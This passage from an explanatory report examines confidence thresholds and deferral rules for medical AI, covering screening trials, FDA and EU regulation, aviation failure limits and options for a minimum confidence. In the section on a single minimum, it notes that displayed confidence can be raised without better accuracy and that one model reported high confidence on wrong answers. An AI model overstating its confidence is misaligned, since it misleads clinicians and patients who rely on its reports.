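Where the AI would answer "cancer", the rule compares the false alarms that doctors would cancel with the cancers they would dismiss. This applies the advice to measure the reviewer's accuracy at each level of AI confidence. Few past cases have any particular score, so CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. Smoothing made almost no difference with plenty of data, but in one American dataset with only 26 cancers to learn from, it worked better than searching directly for the best cut-offs.

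Dvijotham and colleagues used stored scans from 25,856 British women to compare ordinary double reading with a system in which CoDoC either accepted the AI's answer or sent the scan for double reading. At one setting, sensitivity stayed about the same (68.3% against 67.6%), specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9%, and readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The paper's summary reports 25% fewer false positives, though these rates imply about 21%.

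Another setting raised sensitivity to 71.0% and lowered specificity to 95.1%. That specificity counts as "non-inferior" in the paper because the drop was within the margin of five percentage points. In a group this size, the setting would find about 14 more cancers and raise about 250 more false alarms. Many programmes might accept that trade, but the "non-inferior" setting does have a higher false alarm rate.

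The tuberculosis results are more instructive about confidence scores in general. CoDoC combined radiologists with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays from Bangladesh, and it improved on only three of them. For the two best systems, the team let the rule use up to ten separate score ranges and fitted it to the test cases. Even with this unfair advantage, it gained almost nothing. No threshold on the score would have helped, because either doctors were right too rarely where those systems were wrong, or the score couldn't be used to identify those cases.

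Decision referral was later used in working clinics, but CoDoC's published evidence still comes from stored cases. Google DeepMind (2023) described CoDoC's settings as hypothetical when it announced the system. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a later test with British hospitals that used AI in the simpler role of second reader.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) also tested learned deferral. The researchers describe their study as the first such test on real readings of medical images, although CoDoC had used real readings too. On 324 chest X-rays, a standard method that chose between the AI and a radiologist was right 92.0% of the time, no better than the AI alone. Adding a third choice, a radiologist who sees the AI's output, raised this to 97.5%.

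That is a large gain, but it had little to do with confidence. The best model did just as well when it was given only the condition in question as when it was also given the AI's output. It had apparently learned who was best at each condition, which a hospital could list in a short table. The dataset is also small, and the team pooled the readings of up to ten radiologists into one, so the "radiologist" was more like a group than an individual.

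### Answers that no doctor checks

In some tuberculosis programmes, software already decides on its own who gets a laboratory test. Dvijotham and colleagues note that it usually compares an abnormality score with a preset cut-off. A wrong "yes" leads to one unnecessary test, so there is little reason to require high confidence.

Signing off an X-ray as normal is riskier, since nobody may look at it again. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, was approved in Europe to do this in 2022. It reports an X-ray only when it is highly confident that nothing is wrong, and leaves the rest to radiologists. Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested it on stored X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It classified 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays as needing a radiologist, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and signed off 120 of the 429 normal ones.

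The software passed 130 X-rays as normal and 10 were abnormal, so about 1 sign-off in 13 was wrong, even though its sensitivity was 99.1%. Only one of the 10 had a critical finding. The error rate was high because 72% of these patients had something abnormal. If 20% did, as might happen in a clinic with healthier patients, the same software would be wrong in about 1 sign-off in 125. The original radiologists' reports missed far more abnormal X-rays than the software did, so the sign-offs may still have been safer than ordinary practice.

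Diabetic eye screening works without displayed confidence. IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2018, analyses photographs of the retina and either recommends referral, recommends screening again in a year, or rejects the photographs as too poor to judge. In its trial of 900 people with diabetes, it had to exceed 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, and it reached 87.2% and 90.7%.

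Such targets limit errors across a population, but the chance that a particular negative answer is wrong also depends on how common the disease is. With IDx-DR's results, that chance is 1.5% if 10% of patients have the disease and 4.5% if 25% do. Patients get the same negative answer in both cases, even if the software found their retina borderline. Yearly screening makes this more acceptable, because the disease usually progresses slowly enough for the next screening to catch it.

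### Red for serious

Colour-coded AI responses can look like confidence displays when they show severity instead. In a trial at 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, GPT-4o read what the clinician had entered in the patient's record and responded with green for no issues, yellow for minor issues or red for critical concerns (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The colours did not indicate how likely the model was to be right.

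Severity and confidence can easily differ. A 5% chance of meningitis may deserve a red alert because missing it could kill the patient, while a trivial dosing error may deserve only yellow even if the model is nearly certain of it. A clinician who took red to mean "the AI is sure" would misread both alerts. In the Lahore trial, by contrast, the traffic light was based on three models' confidence in the advice. If a hospital used both systems, a red light would be a reason to take the advice more seriously in one and less seriously in the other.

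The trial randomised 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care after a three-year diploma, to work with or without the model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients seen with the model and 2.0% of those seen without it. Failures included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care and harm such as a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, so it provides stronger evidence against a large harm than against a modest benefit.

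Doctors who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated the diagnoses and treatment plans better with the model. They also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers considered these decisions unjustified 72% of the time. Since most of the advice was good, much of this was probably under-reliance, which could help explain why better advice didn't clearly lead to better outcomes. The control group had no model, so the trial can't show whether a confidence signal would have persuaded clinicians to follow more of the good advice.

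### Trials, before-and-after comparisons and replays

Results from the Kenyan clinics also show that a study's design affects what it can establish. An earlier quality-improvement study of about 40,000 visits in the same network linked a nearly identical tool to fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. The randomised trial also found better documented quality of care, but no clear change in patient outcomes. Both results can be true, because many errors do no harm within two weeks and many patients recover whatever the clinician does.

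Randomisation makes it likely that a difference between groups comes from the arrangement under test, but it doesn't show which part of the arrangement caused it. It also does little to help detect very rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients, ten times as many as they had.

Results from different arrangements don't combine well either. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI, a randomised trial, with two prospective studies that weren't randomised. Detection rose by 29% in MASAI, by 4% in the study where AI replaced one of two radiologists, and by 14% in the study where it assisted a single reader. The review calculates an average of 13% but advises against using it, because the studies addressed different questions. Rules can also differ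 widely within one product category. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that, in another arm of the study where AI replaced a radiologist, scans above a preset score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had picked them out.

Before-and-after comparisons are cheaper than trials and cover everyone, including patients and doctors who would never join one. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after AI was introduced in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000, while false positives fell from 2.4% to 1.6% and the workload fell by a third. Missed cancers and false positives both seem to have fallen, which is encouraging because a change only in how readily radiologists recall women would reduce one and increase the other. But the programme might also have changed its staff, its equipment or the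 mix of women it screened, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the AI.

Replaying stored scans is the best way to compare many cut-offs, because each one can be tested on the same patients without risk, and no trial could test them all. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* ran one AI system on 257,671 Danish mammograms with two cut-offs, one matched to the first radiologist's sensitivity and one to that radiologist's specificity. A replay can't show how a radiologist would have responded to the score, though, and it often can't show whether a patient had cancer when only the AI found the scan suspicious, because nobody did a biopsy.

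Replays are also a good way to test software updates, which come much faster than trials. PRAIM's AI models changed three times in under two years. The MASAI team plans to store its mammograms so that it can run new versions on them and compare the results with the known outcomes. That would show whether the same cancers still get a score of 10. A new version would also need monitoring in the clinic, because a replay can't show how radiologists respond to what it shows them.

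## What regulators require, and whether a minimum confidence should be fixed

The developers and researchers behind these medical systems chose the cut-offs themselves. Neither the US guidance on decision-support software nor the EU's AI Act sets a minimum confidence for a single AI answer. The eye-screening system had to meet numerical targets, but they applied to its results across a whole trial. Regulators mostly want to know whether a professional can check the advice, and whether the manufacturer has shown how well the product works overall.

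### Advice that a professional can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software only if it counts as a medical device, and Congress has exempted some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January, explains how the agency applies the exemption. The software has to meet four conditions:

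- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't replace their judgement. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

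A mole classifier fails the first condition no matter how high its confidence is. The fourth condition matters most for displayed confidence. The FDA recommends meeting it by explaining how the developers built and tested the algorithm, and by pointing out missing or unexpected data in the patient's case. A confidence score could be part of that explanation, but the FDA doesn't ask for one.

The FDA comes closest to setting a minimum in an example of software that suggests diagnoses, which may offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The FDA attaches no number to this phrase, so one developer could take it to mean 10% and another 0.1%. A 5% chance of a heart attack is improbable but far from negligible for a patient with chest pain.

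Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify for the exemption, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the advice. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases under time pressure. It would not regulate a program that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from blood pressure and similar data, but would regulate one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't defined which decisions are time-critical.

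The FDA's 2026 policy is looser than the 2022 version it replaced. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the 2022 version required software to offer more than one recommendation, while the FDA now tolerates a single one if only one is clinically appropriate. The FDA also no longer treats risk scores as an automatic reason to regulate. The old policy may have discouraged developers from displaying confidence, since leaving the number out made it easier to avoid regulation.

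Cooley also objects that the FDA cites only one aerospace paper, from 2004, for its concern about automation bias. That is weak support, but later experiments have strengthened the case. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, for example, time pressure increased the influence of AI advice on pathology decisions.

The FDA also assumes that professionals who can review the basis for advice will review it well, which is more doubtful. The physicians who used CORA could read the passages it cited, but they often gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

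### What the FDA wants to know about AI devices

Software that does count as a device needs evidence about its performance. Under FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), still a draft in July 2026, manufacturers would report measures such as sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, broken down by patient group and by operating point (each cut-off that users can select). A public summary would describe the statistical confidence of the predictions where applicable.

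The FDA also warns in the draft that disclosing a serious risk may not be enough to control it. If a classifier misses melanomas on dark skin, for instance, showing lower confidence for those patients would be more honest, but the classifier would still miss the melanomas.

Generative AI may get its own rules. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) invited comments on a discussion paper that is not yet policy. The paper outlines a way to grade risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Developers might also have to pass a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use.

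The tests might cover whether the device recognises urgent situations and explains uncertainty, according to National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes advice to patients any less directive. The experiments with disclaimers give little reason to expect much effect. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

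Patients, care providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments on how the FDA should regulate generative AI in medical devices (Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026). The FDA intends to turn the feedback into formal guidance (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

### Duties in the EU and the UK

The EU's AI Act puts most AI for diagnosis, monitoring and treatment in its high-risk category, as Chakraborty and Setty (2026) explain in *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act*. Three of the Act's articles bear on confidence:

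- Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the instructions for use must state the accuracy and how the provider measured it.
- Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where applicable, to help users interpret the output.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system stay aware of automation bias and override the output.

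None of these articles sets a minimum confidence, or even requires the confidence to be calibrated. A provider could correctly state a product's average accuracy even if the product showed 99% confidence beside answers that were right 85% of the time. The duty on automation bias may achieve little if providers meet it with a warning. In the city-photo experiment by Li and colleagues, people who knew their AI was overconfident followed it less but made no better decisions.

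These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, including emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. EU law on medical devices already applies.

The UK is still reviewing its rules. In 2025 its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up a national commission on AI in healthcare, and a public call for evidence has since closed. *Information on how AI is used in Health* (2025), a background paper for that call, describes the present system, in which makers of low-risk devices declare their own compliance and independent bodies assess riskier devices. Since June 2025, manufacturers have also had to follow stricter rules on monitoring devices in use, including reporting significant increases in incidents too minor to report one by one. Such an increase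 could reveal that a model's confidence no longer matches its accuracy.

Device law covers only software with a medical purpose, but people also ask general chatbots health questions. In a survey cited in the same paper, just under one person in ten said chatbots were the source they used most often for health and care information.

### Failure rates for a whole function

Other safety-critical industries do set numerical limits, but on how often a whole function may fail. European and US rules for large aircraft set the limit for each type of failure according to its severity.

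| Effect of the failure | Highest tolerable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Regulators derived the last figure from past accident rates. There had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident from system faults per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them.

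IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, uses four safety integrity levels. A function that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, may fail at most one time in 10 at the lowest level and at most one time in 10,000 at the highest.

These limits apply to the share of dangerous cases that a safety function misses, which can be high even when most of its answers are right. Suppose a drug-dose checker screens 10,000 prescriptions, of which 100 have a dangerous dose. It catches 78 of the 100 and raises 162 false alarms. Its verdict is right for 98% of prescriptions, but it misses 22% of the dangerous doses, so as a safety function it would fall short of even the lowest level.

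Confidence also doesn't reflect how often people use a system. If a chatbot gives a million answers and each has a 99.9% chance of being right, about 1,000 will be wrong. A safety engineer would start from how many serious errors are tolerable in a year and work back to how reliable each part of the system must be.

Testing alone can't confirm that a system meets the strictest limits. By the 3/n rule, showing that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion hours would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft flying non-stop. Engineers therefore rely on design analysis and backups. Two independent systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This reasoning is harder to apply to learned models, because two models trained on similar data may well fail on the same input.

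The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. It expects the proposal to maintain the current level of safety, so AI would have to fit within the existing system of limits. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team. A second proposal, to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation, was due in 2026. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements as not tied to any particular technology, with rules on data, human oversight and safety over the system's whole life.

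In such a system, a confidence threshold is one of several possible safeguards. For example, low confidence might trigger a switch to a conventional backup. The right threshold would then depend on how good the backup was and how often the whole function could fail.

### Developers' rules and the errors people accept

AI companies publish their own rules for how chatbots should express uncertainty. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that under the October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should be transparent about what they know and don't know. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully follow the document.

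The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), was more specific about uncertainty. It gave wrong medication doses as an example of an error a model might make while trying to help, and listed expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the damage. It ranked responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. It also told models to express uncertainty in ordinary language, not as a percentage, unless someone asked for a number.

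Deciding when to answer requires knowing how serious a wrong answer would be, as in the exam scoring proposed by Kalai and colleagues. This ranking alone doesn't provide that information.

In its constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, but it doesn't set a numerical minimum either. Anthropic doesn't treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, and wants Claude to refer people to emergency services when a life is at risk, even if it can't say more. OpenAI likewise committed in 2025 to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information.

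Regulators could instead ask what error rate people would accept. Lenskjold and colleagues asked this question in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (2023), after an AI that grades arthritis in knee X-rays misclassified a patient at a Copenhagen hospital. Staff in the radiology department would accept an error rate of 11.3% from people but only 6.8% from AI.

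An acceptable average error rate doesn't translate into a minimum confidence for each answer, though. A calibrated AI that gave half its answers at 99% confidence and half at 88% would have an error rate of 6.5%, which these staff would accept, but a minimum of 93% would withhold every answer given at 88%. The survey also covered only one department and a low-risk task, and patients might answer differently. Holding AI to a stricter standard than people can increase errors, if a hospital rejects an AI that is wrong 8% of the time and keeps people who are wrong 11% of the time.

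### One minimum for every answer

The simplest policy would be a single minimum confidence, such as 90%, for every health answer. This would be easy to explain and would give companies a clear duty. It might also address a problem that Goodman and Morgan (2026) describe in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*. They don't propose a number, but they argue that AI is much worse at admitting uncertainty than at solving diagnostic puzzles, that clinical AI probably needs to be less confident and more cautious, and that companies may not build such systems unless regulators require it.

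A single minimum confidence could cause problems for questions about chest pain. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether their chest pain is an emergency, and the chatbot's probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

| Probability of an emergency | People | Emergencies | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 6 | "Not an emergency", 99% |
| 5% | 300 | 15 | "Not an emergency", 95% |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | "Not an emergency", 70% |

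With a 90% minimum, the chatbot would reassure 900 people, 21 of whom need emergency care, and give no answer to the 100 people at highest risk. Raising the minimum to 98% would reduce the number of people falsely reassured from 21 to 6, but 400 people would get no answer, including 45 who need emergency care. If a third of those 45 took the lack of an answer as a reason to wait, 15 people who needed emergency care would stay at home.

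A single minimum confidence also works badly for the dose checker. The next table groups its 10,000 prescriptions by the checker's estimated probability that the dose is dangerous.

| Probability of a dangerous dose | Prescriptions | Dangerous doses |
|---|---|---|
| About 95% | 40 | 38 |
| About 20% | 200 | 40 |
| About 0.2% | 9,760 | 22 |

If the checker could raise an alert only when it was at least 90% confident, it would catch 38 of the 100 dangerous doses instead of 78. A minimum for calling a dose safe could be too easy to meet. Since 99% of the doses are safe, a program that approved every prescription at 99% confidence would be perfectly calibrated and would pass a 95% minimum without catching any dangerous doses.

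Companies could also meet a minimum-confidence rule by raising the displayed number without improving accuracy, and GPT-6 Sol already gave a confidence of at least 90% for many wrong answers to medical examination questions. A regulator would have to set the minimum for measured accuracy instead of displayed confidence, and accuracy varies with the patients and the type of question.

### Minimums that depend on the harm

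A regulator could set different confidence thresholds depending on the consequences of a mistake. The FDA's discussion paper suggests this approach, although it contains no confidence levels. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports considering both a device's independence and the consequences of an error. It also warns that a badly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools.

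For chest pain, suppose that missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as sending someone to hospital needlessly. The action threshold is then about 2%. The chatbot would tell 400 people to get emergency help, including 45 of the 51 who need it. The other 355 would make needless trips, which some health services might consider too many. A 98% minimum confidence separates the same 400 people from the rest, but the chatbot would give them no advice.

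For the dose checker, suppose that missing a dangerous dose and wrongly changing a safe one are each 20 times as bad as taking up a pharmacist's time with a review, and that pharmacists always judge correctly. The checker should then alert a pharmacist when the probability of danger is above 5%, but change the dose by itself only above 95%. A probability between the two justifies an alert but not an automatic change, which supports the FDA's idea of considering independence as well as harm.

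Experts would disagree about these ratios, as they do about thresholds for heart drugs. A regulator could still publish the ratio it used, so that doctors and patients could challenge it. Checking the result is harder, because showing that the chatbot misses fewer than 1% of emergencies would take about 300 emergencies without a miss. At the rate in the example, that means following up nearly 6,000 users with chest pain. A hospital could test its dose checker more easily, because it has records of the prescriptions and can ask pharmacists to review them.

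### Evidence about people and AI together

Another option is to require evidence that people make better decisions with the AI, whatever its confidence. The FDA's proposed clinical confirmation could include such evidence. Goodman and Morgan call for large trials that track doctors' real decisions and patients' outcomes, particularly where AI hands a case to a doctor.

The dose checker shows why such evidence matters. Suppose pharmacists working alone catch 90 of the 100 dangerous doses, so 10 reach patients. With the checker, they handle all the alerts correctly but may look less carefully at the 22 dangerous doses it missed. If they still catch 90% of those, about 2 reach patients. If they catch only 50%, 11 do, which is worse than having no checker. The checker's confidence scores are the same in both cases, so any minimum confidence would be met in both or in neither.

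For the chatbot, the equivalent evidence would be whether people with chest pain got help in time. Clear instructions and accurate probabilities don't help if users ignore or misread them.

But trials are slow, and most, like the one in Kenyan clinics, are too small to measure rare harms. Developers may also update a model several times before a trial ends. A trial can show whether the chosen threshold works with real users, but it doesn't remove the need for one, because the software still needs a rule for handling each case.

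### Hidden scores and withheld answers

If a model's confidence is unreliable, its developer could hide the number. Dolphin and Knowles tested models on skin photographs and advise clinics not to rely on confidence thresholds with those models. OpenAI's 2025 rules told models not to volunteer percentages.

Hiding the percentage makes sense when it barely varies. But people still form an impression of a chatbot's confidence without one, as Steyvers and colleagues found when people read ordinary answers with no score. For chest pain, an instruction to call an ambulance is probably more useful than any percentage. Replacing the dose checker's percentages with two levels of alert might lose little, since three levels worked as well as exact probabilities in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

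Withholding the whole answer is riskier. A chatbot that can't assess chest pain should still say how to get urgent help, because the person asking may have nobody else to consult. A summary by phosseini of health examples in an earlier Model Spec says a model should respond to someone who feels dizzy by giving general information about possible causes and suggesting they see a professional. That would be a poor answer for chest pain unless advice about emergency care came first.

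Silence from a dose checker is dangerous because doctors will take it as approval. If the checker lacks data on the patient's weight or kidney function, it should report that it couldn't check the dose. This fits the FDA's recommendation that software point out missing data. The hospital would also have to test how people respond to the message, since clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues missed more diagnoses when they learned that a model had abstained.

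### Thresholds that hospitals choose

Finally, regulators could leave the threshold to the people who use the system. The FDA's draft allows this if the manufacturer describes the available operating points, how it chose them and who may change them. Wynants and colleagues point out that patients and doctors weigh harms differently, which also favours some local choice.

Letting each hospital set the alert threshold works fairly well for software that flags dangerous drug doses. A children's ward might want an alert when a dose has a 2% probability of being dangerous, while a general ward whose pharmacists are ignoring most alerts might do better at 10%. The hospital can look up how many dangerous doses each setting would have missed. But it might also raise the threshold because it has too few pharmacists, and patients would probably never know. A regulator could limit this by approving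 a range of settings and requiring the hospital to record its reasons for choosing one.

Local choice is much less suitable for the chatbot. Someone with chest pain at home has no clinician to choose a threshold and can't reasonably choose one themselves. The developer has to decide in advance when the chatbot will recommend emergency care. If the regulator doesn't review that decision, a private company alone will decide how many needless trips to hospital are acceptable to avoid one missed heart attack.
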